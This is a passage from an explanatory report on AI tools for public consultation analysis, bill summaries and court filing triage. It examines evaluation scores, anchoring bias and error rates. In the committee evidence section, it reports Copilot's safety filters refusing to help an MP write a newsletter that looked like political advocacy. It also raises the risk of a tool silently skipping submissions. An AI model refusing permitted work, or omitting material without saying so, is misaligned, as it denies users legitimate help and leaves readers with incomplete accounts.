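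Staff can write the prose from the table of counts or have a model draft it. CAT's users write their own reports and read responses to choose quotations, which gives them another chance to notice a bad label. The Consult and CAT evaluations score theme lists and labels, not finished reports, so they can't show whether the wording was fair.

### What Consult's scores compare

The largest test of Consult used the Department for Work and Pensions' 2025 Pathways to Work consultation, on reforms to health and disability benefits. In the test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In the first round, two reviewers separately checked Consult's labels on each of 17,000 responses. In the second, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any ticks they thought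 were wrong.

| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewer against reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Pathways to Work, campaign responses, first round | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
| Pathways to Work, campaign responses, second round | About 0.86 | Not measured |

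The two reviewers in the first round gave identical answers 65% of the time, and reviewers in the second round left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so they found about three omissions for every wrong label. The Incubator attributes this to people's tendency to include themes, but Consult may also miss themes. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator takes this as evidence that no common theme was missing, but about 3,200 responses still made a point that no theme on the list covered.

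Work on the theme list had begun before the consultation closed. After it closed, a reviewer checked Consult's labels on 200 responses to each question to see whether later responses were different, and the F1 score was 0.849. This is good evidence of how well Consult matched responses to the listed themes, but a weak test for new themes, because a reviewer has no theme to assign to a point that isn't on the list.

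For the water responses, the UK government reported that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. If agreement means an identical set of themes, Consult can have matched exactly one group only on the 45% of responses where the groups disagreed, so it must have matched both on at least 38%. It can have matched both on at most the 55% where they agreed. Its average rate of agreement with a single group was therefore between about 60% and 69%, which is still better than 55%, but by much less than the announcement suggests.

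### Why scores rise when reviewers see the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A person who labels a response from scratch has to work out which themes it raises, while a reviewer who sees two themes already ticked mostly checks whether they look wrong. When the choice is debatable, it is easiest to leave them ticked, which moves the reviewer's answer towards the machine's. The evaluators then treat the reviewer's answer as correct, so the machine's score goes up even though its work hasn't changed.

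*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people who made more than 7,000 labelling decisions on subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers scored the models against these assisted labels instead of unaided ones, F1 rose by up to 0.56 on some labels. The participants were paid online workers, and policy staff who know the subject may be less influenced by suggestions. But the effect on some labels was several times the 0.106 gap between Consult's two headline scores.

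Anchoring could produce the Pathways to Work figures even if Consult were no better than a person. As a made-up example, suppose that any two people working alone would give a response identical themes 60% of the time, and that Consult would match any one person equally often. Suppose also that both reviewers see Consult's answer, and that each accepts it without real thought on a random third of responses. Consult then matches a reviewer on that third and on 60% of the rest, or 73% in total. The two reviewers match each other on the one response in nine where both accepted Consult's answer and on 60% of the others, or 64% in total. These totals are close to the published figures of 73% and 65%.

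These figures don't prove that the reviewers deferred so often, since a better tool could also produce them. The reviewers did change 27% of Consult's answers in the second round, and they spent longer on long responses. But the median review took 19 seconds. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which take about eight seconds to read, leaving little time to consider each theme on the list.

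The two headline scores also come from different rounds. The reviewers' 0.710 is from the first round, and Consult's 0.816 is from the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. Scores can change a lot between rounds. In the first round of campaign responses, Consult agreed with each reviewer slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other, but its score almost doubled in the second, to 0.86.

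An earlier and much smaller trial avoided most of these problems. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses themselves, and DSIT compared their answers and Consult's with those of a senior adviser. Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers agreed with each other 62% of the time. On this evidence, Consult was a little worse than experienced staff, although the two advisers made procedural slips, such as skipping a response, on 29 of 1,200 occasions. The trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

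### What CAT's blind and live scores add

CAT is the better test of anchoring because the Department for Transport scored it against both independent labels and corrected ones. Its F1 for mapping was 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing CAT's answers, and 0.93 when social researchers corrected CAT's labels in live use. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while recall rose only from 0.90 to 0.93, so most of the improvement came from themes that CAT assigned and people accepted. Anchoring would have this effect, because people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. But a label can also draw attention to a point the reader had overlooked, in which case the higher score partly reflects correct labelling.

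The gap of 0.18 doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because the two tests used different questions. The blind test covered about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. For eight of those questions, paid online workers both wrote and labelled the answers. The live test covered 720 responses to seven questions, six of which came from a consultation on booking driving tests. Even within the blind test, CAT averaged about 0.82 on the three questions labelled by the Department's researchers and 0.72 on the other eight. Some of the gap may therefore come from careless human labels or harder questions. The Department could settle this by having half of the researchers label a set of live responses from scratch, having the other half correct CAT's labels for the same responses, and comparing the results.

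The Department also used kappa scores to compare CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Kappa allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On the eight questions from online workers, CAT agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. On the one blind question with figures for trained researchers, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and CAT scored 0.60 with them. On a live question about transport in Kharkiv, people scored 0.75 with each other and CAT scored 0.92 with them. These last two comparisons rest on 50 responses each, but they fit the same pattern, with CAT scoring higher than the researchers only where they had seen its answer.

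CAT and people also agreed on 93% of individual decisions in the blind test, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most responses contain few of the themes on the list. If a response contains two themes out of fifteen, a machine that marks no themes would still agree with a person on 13 of the 15 decisions, or 87%.

Consult's headline F1 of 0.816 should be read in the same way. It shows that reviewers who see Consult's labels usually accept them, not that Consult is more accurate than a person. The 0.710 isn't a score for unaided people, since both of those reviewers had also seen Consult's labels. A fair comparison would have two people label the same responses without seeing Consult's labels, then compare all three sets using one list of themes.

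### Whether the tools treat groups differently

Pathways to Work was a consultation about disability, so unequal treatment of disabled people would have been especially damaging. The Incubator for AI found almost none. Reviewers changed Consult's labels on 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of those from people who reported none. The F1 scores for the two groups were 0.819 and 0.815, respectively. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from the first group, 4.39% from the second, and 5.80% from people who preferred not to say.

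These large samples make a big difference in average performance unlikely. But the reviewers had seen Consult's answers here too. If Consult misread a phrase common among people with a particular condition, and reviewers did not correct the label, the error would not appear in any of these figures. The analysis also treats everyone with a disability or health condition as one category, so the averages can hide a problem that affects a small group.

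The Department for Transport's test of CAT used labels that people had made without seeing the machine's answers, so anchoring can't have hidden a difference. The test covered three questions and about 1,200 online workers, and found no consistent pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But only seven workers had no formal qualifications, and all were comfortable enough with written English to do paid tasks online. The test hardly included people who struggle to write a response, whose answers a model might misread most.

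### Wider use of Consult

Officials read every response by hand when Consult handled the Scottish consultation. They would soon stop doing so on major consultations, according to a May 2025 UK government press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, but would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses. By 2026 Consult had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping* plan. Under that plan, all central departments will get access from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand already exceeds capacity, and the UK government is asking departments to join a waiting list (*Consult*, 2026).

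The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking everything, but only once they had more confidence in the mapping. The published scores don't fully justify that confidence, because every live Pathways to Work score relies on reviewers who saw the AI's answer first. A department that joins in 2027 could run its own blind comparison on a few hundred responses before deciding how much to check.

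### Written evidence to committees

Legislatures have less evidence about how well these tools work. Davies says that the House of Lords' trial tool for summarising written evidence has shown potential to help staff manage and analyse what they receive, but gives no accuracy figures. The next steps are to test the tool with committees and develop it from a local experiment into a dependable tool for both Houses. Parliament is also looking for the best way to choose an AI tool for select committees more generally.

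She proposes an evaluation plan because she has noticed that different groups often describe the same project differently once it ends. Before starting, digital staff, users and a manager would agree on what problem they want to solve, whether it needs AI, and how the project might end. The plan allows for technical assessments but sets no standard of accuracy. For summaries of evidence, it would be sensible to agree also on how many missing points a committee would tolerate, before anyone has seen the results.

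During Parliament's trial of Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, its safety filters stopped one MP from writing a newsletter because they can block text that looks like political advocacy. Consultation tools may have the same problem, which matters because most evidence to a committee is advocacy of some kind. It is a nuisance if a tool reports that it has refused to process a submission, but if it skips the submission without reporting it, readers may not know that the summary is incomplete.

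The scores for Consult and CAT are hard to apply to committee evidence. The responses in CAT's mapping tests averaged between 28 and 71 words, depending on the consultation. A committee submission may run to many pages, follow no set questions and rely on a table in an appendix. CAT's most similar pilot was a call for evidence on net zero ports, where responses averaged 260 words. Staff reviewed all of CAT's mapping there and liked it, but didn't calculate a score. The Water Commission had experts read its long submissions individually, and committees would be wise to do the same for their main witnesses.

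The one published test on parliamentary submissions is of little use for judging current tools. In early 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a trial for Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, in which Llama2-70B, an early open model from Meta, summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age (2024) reports that human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the model's scored 35. Assessors said the model's summaries missed points, contained wrong information and were wordy. The team had spent only a week adjusting the model and its instructions, and today's models are far more capable.

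The method is less dated. Five ASIC staff graded whole summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them, although three said afterwards that they had suspected it. Grading whole summaries tests what a committee member would read, and someone could repeat the exercise with a current model in a few days.

### Comment tools in American agencies

American agencies have begun to use similar tools on public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses one to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. *When Models Disagree* (2026) also mentions a comment-analysis pilot at the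 Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department.

A stance label doesn't show which comments an agency must answer. For example, a comment supporting a vaccine rule could mention in passing that the rule gives the wrong storage temperature.

Stance totals can also mislead when opinion is lopsided. In Consult's early trial, the tool agreed with the senior adviser on stance about 85% of the time. Suppose a tool with that accuracy sorts 10,000 comments, of which 9,000 oppose a rule and 1,000 support it, and gets 15% of each group wrong. It would count 1,350 opponents as supporters and 150 supporters as opponents. The agency would then report 2,200 comments in support, more than twice the true number. It could correct the total using error rates from a sample that people had labelled blind, but it still wouldn't know which comments were misclassified.

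## Drafting summaries and analyses of bills

A bill summary should be easier to check than a summary of what people think of the bill, because it describes what the bill would do, and both the bill and the law it would change are fixed texts. But many of the people who rely on bill summaries have no time to read either text.

### What a summary and an analysis contain

When a member of Congress introduces a bill, analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) describe its main provisions in about 250 words, according to an archived guide from the Library of Congress, which houses CRS. After a committee reports the bill or a chamber passes it, the analysts write a longer digest of its effect on government programmes and current law, and another after each later major step.

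A bill analysis covers more. It usually goes through the bill section by section and draws on several kinds of source.

| Part of the analysis | Where the facts are |
|---|---|
| Effect on existing law | The bill and the laws it amends |
| Who is affected | Definitions in the bill and in existing law, plus outside statistics |
| Cost | Usually an estimate by a fiscal office |
| Dates | The bill's clauses on when it takes effect and which cases it covers |
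| Arguments for and against | Testimony, submissions and debate |

Only the dates come mostly from the bill itself. A model given only the bill must leave the other rows thin or fill them with guesses. Arguments are the easiest part to fake because a model can write plausible ones for and against almost anything. An analysis should therefore name the witness or organisation behind each argument.

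Rizzoni (2024) reports in *Parliaments as an example of "generative artificial intelligence"* that research staff at the Italian Chamber of Deputies prepare a brief on the legal aspects of every bill on a committee's agenda. The Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel names the drafting attorney and the policy analyst in its bill descriptions, so members with doubts know whom to call.

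Huge bills often reach members of Congress only hours before a vote, the Washington Examiner reports. About 12 Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts write the bill summaries, and members introduce roughly 17,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026). To cover every bill, each analyst would have to finish about three per working day. They prioritise bills going to the floor and summarise about 97% of those, typically a day before the debate. The Citizen Portal article is AI-written, so its figures need some caution.

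Members and their staff have started using AI on their own. McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, that AI use among legislative staff rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025 in a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. The share of offices with a formal policy rose only from 20% to 23.5% in the same survey. Kansas lawmaker Hoheisel told the radio station KMUW (2026) that chatbots had given him false information, especially about case law. His colleague Stephanie Sawyer Clayton prefers to read the testimony herself and points out that writing summaries is already the job of legislative staff.

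### What Congress has tried

In 2024 the interim director of CRS, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that CRS had a "huge backlog" of bill summaries and planned to develop five models to help with it, FedScoop reported. His successor, Karen Donfried, presented the results to the Committee on House Administration on 25 June 2026. CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026). Legis1, a congressional news service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which means fewer than 90 passed.

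This is the closest any legislature has come to giving an error rate for bill summaries, but it is hard to interpret. A draft apparently had to meet all four standards, so it would fail for one wrong date just as it would for invented content. If a model's drafts met each standard 40% of the time, independently of the others, only 2.6% would meet all four. The accounts of the hearing don't break down the failures by model or standard, or mention whether the models could see the laws that the bills amended. They also don't include a comparable figure for human analysts, few of whose first drafts would reach the public unedited.

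Two years of testing must also have included models that are now badly out of date. The result is therefore good evidence that CRS could not publish what those models wrote, but weak evidence about current models. It also doesn't show whether analysts work faster when they correct a draft than when they write from scratch, which is what matters for the backlog.

CRS has since narrowed its aim. Donfried told the committee that staff had divided summary writing into steps, and that AI might first help identify which bills are going to the floor, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. Analysts would still write the summaries. She also asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists. In fiscal 2027, CRS plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and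 Microsoft Copilot. The comparison would be more useful than the first trial if CRS published the errors by type.

According to the Committee on House Administration, Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarises introduced bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement for less than a dollar per analysis. At that price, analysing the more than 15,000 bills that Legis1 counted in the current Congress would cost at most about $15,000, so nearly all the expense lies in checking the drafts. In describing the tool, the committee gives no error rate and doesn't say who reviews the output.

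The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use AI, after one of her amendment summaries had reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. The leftover words suggest that no one read the summary through before submitting it.

### State legislatures

Utah's legislative research office was already piloting a tool that helps analysts write bill summaries in plainer language when the Utah Legislature considered its *Resolution Encouraging Innovation in Legislative Analysis and Information Services* (2026), known as SJR 17. The resolution encourages legislative staff to use AI in a way that preserves human oversight and protects confidential information, but it contains no limit on errors and no request to count them. Senator Emily Buss, presenting it to a committee, said someone in the office would still review everything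 for accuracy, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate Judiciary Committee backs resolution encouraging cautious use of AI* (2026). The committee backed the resolution on 4 March 2026, but two days later the Senate struck its enacting clause and filed it without a floor vote, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

Citizen Portal's article, which is also AI-written, calls the measure "SGR 17" and describes it as encouraging "state agencies", but the resolution addresses legislative staff. This mistake misstates who the measure covers and would take seconds to find in the official text.

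A Senate amendment to a 2025 Connecticut bill added a generative AI study and pilot programme, and generative AI programmes at the Office of Legislative Management, according to a staff analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). The summary of the amendment doesn't specify whether the programmes would draft bill summaries or who would review them. In Iowa, House staff from both parties used a commercial platform called Legible in 2025 to analyse bills and track more than 2,000 of them, McNally reports. None of the three states appears to have published an error rate.

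### Brazil, Italy and France

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a set of AI tools called Ulysses. When a member asks for a new bill, one tool gives the legislative expert handling the request at least 12 similar documents, such as existing bills and earlier requests, according to the IPU's *Retrieval of relevant documents for the lawmaking expert handling an MP's demand* (2024). Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high volume legislative tasks* reports that the office receives more than 20,000 requests a year, that the Chamber's secretary-general has stressed the need for human review at every stage, and that nobody has measured or published any gain in accuracy.

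The Italian Senate has described a service that would summarise bills for visitors to its website. Its plan, in the IPU's *Document summarization* (2024), lists the visitors and the Senate's IT and web team as participants, but no legal or research staff. Taglialatela's *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* reports that the Chamber of Deputies is testing a tool called Norma on complex documents. The Chamber is also testing tools for drafting texts and amendments, and all of the tools are under human oversight. Neither chamber appears to have published error rates.

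France has the best measurements, though for amendments rather than whole bills. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier et al., 2024) describes a model that the finance ministry trained on 15,397 amendments from 2023, each paired with the factual summary an official wrote for a minister. Officials used the system on the 2024 finance bill, which attracted about 5,400 amendments. Much of the work was saved without a language model, because simple text matching found existing counterparts for about one amendment in six and staff could reuse the earlier work.

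Ten experienced tax drafters scored summaries of 30 amendments in a blind review. Summaries by the drafters and their colleagues averaged 16.5 out of 20, and the model's averaged 15.1. Individual scores varied so widely that the gap may be due to chance. A larger general model with no special training scored 15.5 when its instructions included a few examples. Models have improved greatly since. The study's weakness is that Gesnouin and colleagues report overall marks rather than counts of errors, and a drafter could give 15 to a clear summary with one wrong figure.

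### Why bill text is hard to summarise

One amendment that Gesnouin and colleagues reproduce would replace €500 with €600, €200 with €300 and €800 with €1,000 in a paragraph of the French tax code, without identifying what any of the amounts are for. The sponsors' attached statement explains only the third change, which raises the yearly cap on a tax-free allowance for employees who cycle or share cars to work. A reader has to open the tax code to understand the other two.

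The statement also suggests that the state could pay half of the allowance, but the operative text does not provide for this. The amendment creates an extra tobacco tax that the statement does not mention. French members routinely add such clauses to get round a constitutional bar on amendments that reduce revenue, so a summary headed "New tobacco tax" would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

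American bills have the same gap between purpose and effect. *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a CRS guide, explains that titles, headings and general statements of purpose usually can't override the plain words of the provisions. The guide offers this as advice on reading bills, and it applies equally to a model, which may rely on a strongly worded title when the clauses are obscure.

Single words and digits matter more in bills than in most prose. Replacing "may" with "shall" turns a power into a duty. Plural Policy's *Summarizing Bills with Generative AI*, a vendor's blog post, notes that raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change one character. A model may also recall the old wording from its training. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) made one small change to a passage of a US statute, such as adding one to a number, and asked models to repeat the passage.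 In the shortest version of the test, GPT-4-turbo got 77 of 100 right and gave the old wording in seven, while Claude 3.5 got 97 right and never gave the old wording. Both models are now obsolete, but the test is still worth running on newer ones.

A definition can make a duty broader than it looks. For example, a duty on "employers" applies to any household that pays a cleaner if a definition forty pages earlier includes such households. If the bill inserts its clauses into an Act that already defines the term, the definition may not be in the bill.

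Bills also change as they move through the legislature. The Senate amendment that added Connecticut's AI programmes removed provisions on AI developers, a duty of reasonable care and enforcement by the attorney general. Someone relying on a summary of the earlier version would have prepared to debate provisions that were no longer in the bill.

### Replacing "90 days" with "30 days"

Suppose a Tenancies (Faster Decisions) Bill contains this clause: "In section 14(2) of the Tenancies Act, replace '90 days' with '30 days'." A model given only the bill can correctly report that a time limit falls from 90 days to 30, but not whose limit it is. If it guesses from the title, it may make up a plausible answer, such as that the housing tribunal would have to decide cases within 30 days.

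Section 14(2) gives tenants 90 days from the landlord's notice to challenge a rent increase. A model given that section can explain that the bill, which sounded like it would help tenants, would cut the time they have to object by two-thirds.

Section 22 of the Act also applies the limit in section 14(2) to people challenging an eviction. Section 11 gives the landlord 42 days from the notice to hand over the accounts that justify the increase. At present, a tenant who receives the accounts on the last day still has 48 days to decide. Under the bill, her deadline would pass 12 days before the landlord's.

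| What the model receives | What it can correctly report |
|---|---|
| The bill | A limit in section 14(2) falls from 90 to 30 days |
| The bill and section 14 | Tenants get 30 days instead of 90 to challenge a rent increase |
| The bill and the whole Act | The new limit also covers evictions, and it can expire before tenants see the landlord's accounts |

A search for references to section 14(2) would find the eviction rule but not the problem with the accounts, because section 11 never mentions section 14. To find that problem, someone has to compare the two periods. A current model may well do so if it is given the whole Act and told to look for conflicting deadlines, but having the text doesn't guarantee that it will.

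The analysis should also cover how the bill affects notices served before it takes effect. For example, the bill might take effect on 1 July, after a landlord has served a notice on 1 May. Under the current law, the tenant has until 30 July to apply. If the new limit covers existing notices, her deadline would have passed on 31 May, a month before the law changed. If the bill doesn't settle the point, the analysis should include this while members can still amend the bill. The number of tenants who apply between day 31 and day 90 has to come from the tribunal, because it isn't in the Act.

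### Why standard tests miss this

BillSum, a widely used collection, pairs more than 22,000 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California with human-written summaries, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025). In the version that *Thomson* (2026) describes, one model summarises the text of a bill, and a second compares the result with the human summary for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. The first model does not receive the existing law that the bill would amend, so if the human summary explains the bill's effect on that law, the model can match it only by recalling the statute from its training data or by guessing.

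Careful instructions can make the problem worse. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt for summarising EU legislation that requires the model to keep "shall", "may" and "should" distinct, and not to present statements from the introductory recitals as legal obligations. Both are good rules for any bill. The prompt also forbids cross-references and comparisons with other laws that are absent from the source. This guards against fabrication, but if the source were only the tenancy bill, it would also forbid the one explanation that members need. Including the Tenancies Act in the source solves this without loosening the rule.

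### Checks for bill summaries

Every claim in a summary should cite by number the clause it describes and, where that clause changes existing law, the section it changes. Staff can then list the clauses that the summary doesn't cite. If a bill has 40 clauses and the summary cites 31, somebody reads the other nine and decides whether leaving them out was right. Numbered clauses make this easier than checking a summary of thousands of letters for omissions. The check won't catch a clause that the summary cites but only half explains.

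To check a summary of a bill that amends existing law, staff need the consolidated text, which is the law with all earlier amendments written into it. They apply the bill's changes to that text, mark the differences, and compare the result with the summary. In France, a government office consolidates the law by hand, and people drafting new legislation start from its version, although only the original and amending texts have legal force. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) describes software meant to apply amendments without interpreting them. Ordinary software with fixed rules suits this step better than a language model because it can stop when the wording a bill would replace isn't in the law. For example, if a bill replaces "90 days" but another Act changed that to "60 days" last month, the software would find no match, and members should hear about that before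 they vote.

Each new version of the bill needs a fresh summary with the version and date at the top. A model asked to update the old summary may keep a sentence about a clause that has been removed. Changes to a clause can also make the old summary wrong. If a committee changed the tenancy bill's 30 days to 60, tenants would have 18 days left after the landlord's deadline for handing over the accounts, so a warning in the old summary would no longer be correct.

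Staff can adapt the test by Blair-Stanek and colleagues to check whether a tool bases its summary on the version of the bill it was given. They change one number or one "shall" in a copy of the bill, run the tool again and see whether the summary changes to match. They should keep the altered copy separate from the real one.

Idaho's guidance, which McNally describes, requires legislative staff to check every figure and statement by hand before using it in official work. This rule is sensible for a one-page summary, but a long analysis may need the sampling methods covered in a later section.

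Finally, staff who support the bill and staff who oppose it should both read the draft and mark anything wrong or missing, with a clause number for each objection. Opponents of the tenancy bill might object to "speeds up rent disputes", and supporters to "strips tenants of their rights". Both could probably accept "tenants would have 30 days instead of 90 to challenge a rent increase". A nonpartisan editor should settle the remaining disagreements and accept only objections that cite the bill's text. This works worst on bills that everyone likes, since nobody is looking hard for flaws, and both sides could easily miss the eviction rule in section 22. It also takes time, and if the summary normally arrives a day before the debate, the reviewers will have a few hours at most.

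## Sorting court filings by machine

Before a judge can read a filing or a summary of it, someone at the court has to triage it, which means sorting it by type, urgency or completeness to decide who handles it and when. Courts began to automate triage before language models could write a usable summary.

### The jobs within triage

Suppose a tenant sends a housing court a handwritten letter: "They are changing the locks on Thursday and I never got any papers." The letter has no heading or case number. A good clerk would see at once that the tenant is asking the court to stop an eviction and take the letter to the duty judge. A machine has to do several separate jobs to reach the same result.

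| Job | What the machine produces | What a mistake could do to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the document type | A label, such as "motion" or "appeal" | Staff file it as correspondence |
| Spotting defects | A list of missing items | The court returns it for lack of a case number |
| Grouping similar cases | A group or legal theme | The tenant gets an answer that fits other tenants |
| Flagging urgency | A flag or a place in the queue | A judge reads it on Friday |
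| Routing | The name of a judge, clerk or office | It waits on the wrong desk |

Mistakes add up when the jobs run one after another. If the machine does each of the five correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of filings get through without a mistake. An early mistake may also prevent a later check. For example, software that checks only motions for urgency would skip a letter it had labelled as correspondence.

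### Changing the order of work or deciding what gets read

Some sorting only changes the order in which staff read filings, putting the flagged ones first. Other sorting determines whether anyone looks at a filing, for instance when software rejects it as defective. The vendor File & ServeXpress offers both as phases of one product. In the first, the software points staff to possible problems. In the second, it accepts or rejects filings under rules the court has set. The company still shows court staff making the final decision, but this protects a filer only if staff open the rejected filings instead of approving a list.

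Misplacing a filing in the queue is usually less serious, because someone will eventually find it, but that depends on how long the queue is. Indian courts have a backlog of more than 50 million cases, which would take over 300 years to clear at the current pace, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. A filing at the back of that queue is effectively rejected, as is the tenant's letter in any court that takes more than a few days to reach it.

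DAKSH's *The Silent Gatekeeper* argues that listing urgent cases, categorising filings and flagging defects get less scrutiny than any other stage of court work, although errors there can deny people justice. The published evidence supports this, since courts and vendors describe in some detail what their sorting tools do but rarely publish error rates.

### Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court hears an extraordinary appeal, its main type of constitutional appeal, only if the issue matters beyond the parties. This test is called general repercussion, and the court keeps a list of themes that meet it. VICTOR, an AI system that the court developed, helps triage and categorise these appeals, according to Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas in *Uma análise da adequação normativa e constitucional do Projeto Victor*.

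The software first has to find the appeal in the case file. Files often arrive as unindexed PDFs that combine several documents, some of them poor scans with stamps, stains and handwriting. For *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018), four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents as one of five main types or as "others". Researchers used 70% of them to train a classifier and held back 10% to test it. The test portion contained only 63 extraordinary appeals, so each one the classifier missed would have lowered its recall for that type by 1.6 percentage points.

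Assigning the right theme is harder. *GLARE* (2024) describes a similar task at the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law. Staff compare the facts of each appeal with the court's list of themes, which grows as laws change. Some themes are hard to tell apart. For example, two concern the same limitation period in the same article of the same law. A classifier also can't assign themes added since it was trained. If it picks the wrong theme and nobody notices, the court may apply a ruling that addresses a different legal question.

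The Supreme Federal Court has since added RAFA, which classifies cases by the UN's development goals; VitórIA, which groups cases on similar subjects; and MARIA, which drafts text. Coelho (2025) examined how the court has handled transparency and explainability in VICTOR. It is unclear how much the court still relies on VICTOR in 2026.

### German tools for mass claims

German courts have received huge numbers of nearly identical lawsuits from owners of diesel cars and passengers on delayed flights. The local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa is based, had about 37,300 cases, according to a paper from the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW). Judges can work much faster if they hear similar cases together.

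OLGA sorts diesel appeals at the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. It extracts features from each case, assigns the case to a group and shows the judge where in the file it found each feature, according to IBM's *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024). The judge can quickly check a feature that OLGA has found. But if OLGA misses an unusual argument in one owner's appeal, it may put the appeal in a group where everyone expects the standard answer.

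FraUKe, built for air passenger claims at Frankfurt's local court, extracted details from the pleadings and suggested passages for rulings. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Large Language Models in der Rechtsprechung* (Mielke and Wolff, 2023) describes FraUKe and OLGA as early examples of software that assists judges. The states of Hesse and Brandenburg later agreed to use FraUKe, according to the Brandenburg justice ministry's announcement, *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“*.

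By April 2026, OLGA was in live use and FraUKe was a completed project that had produced a demonstration tool in 2022, according to *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a position paper by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts. Several states are developing MAKI, which structures, summarises and compares the contents of files in mass claims. Brandenburg joined in June 2025, according to its ministry's *KI-Projekt MAKI* (2025), and regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück are testing it. The position paper's entries for the three tools give no error rates.

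The court presidents also recommend choosing the simplest reliable method, which often isn't AI. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia use an ordinary search function to recognise air passenger claims and copy the parties' names and addresses into the case system. Hesse tested another simple tool, software robots for repetitive office steps, but dropped plans for wider use because the robots saved so little time.

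Routing raises a particular problem in Germany, because the constitution entitles people to a judge chosen in advance under general rules. If those rules assign cases by subject, software that misidentifies the subject sends the case to the wrong judge.

### Automated docketing in Florida

When a filing arrives, a clerk enters its type, date and parties in the docket, the court's log of the case. In a 2017 test in Okaloosa County, software did this in about two minutes per filing, compared with seven for a person, according to Court Tech Bulletin's *Clerk Bot* (2017). In Charlotte County, software checks electronic filings for errors, extracts the data and sends doubtful filings to staff, Smart Cities Connect reports. In August 2025, Palm Beach County was using AI to index documents and process court records, according to the county clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025).

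Charlotte County's system also learns from the changes staff make to low-confidence filings, which should help it process similar filings. But staff don't review high-confidence filings, so the system can't learn from its mistakes on those. Sending staff a few high-confidence filings to review each day would fill that gap.

The only accuracy figure for docketing comes from a vendor, Tyler Technologies, whose *On the Docket* reports 85% for an unnamed county that automated simple filings such as changes of address. If this is the share of filings that the software handled correctly, it got 15 in every 100 wrong, even though they were simple. That error rate may be acceptable if a clerk checks each entry, since correcting a few fields is quicker than typing them all, but it would make the software a poor basis for rejecting filings.

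Since July 2025, Florida's rule 2.525(f) has allowed clerks to send filings to a correction queue only for a short list of reasons, according to the Duval County Clerk of Courts' *Important Notice for All Electronic Filers* (2025). A rule like this helps with automation because a court can check every machine rejection against the list.

### Defect detection in India

The Indian Supreme Court's registry and IIT Madras, an engineering university, have built a tool that checks petitions and their annexes for faults in formatting, metadata and compliance with the filing rules, so officials can concentrate on matters of substance. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file at the court, had access to the prototype. The tool was still in a pilot with a limited group of these lawyers in February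 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The court has also tested tools for correcting defects, according to a later answer in the Parliament of India. No accuracy figure appears to be public.

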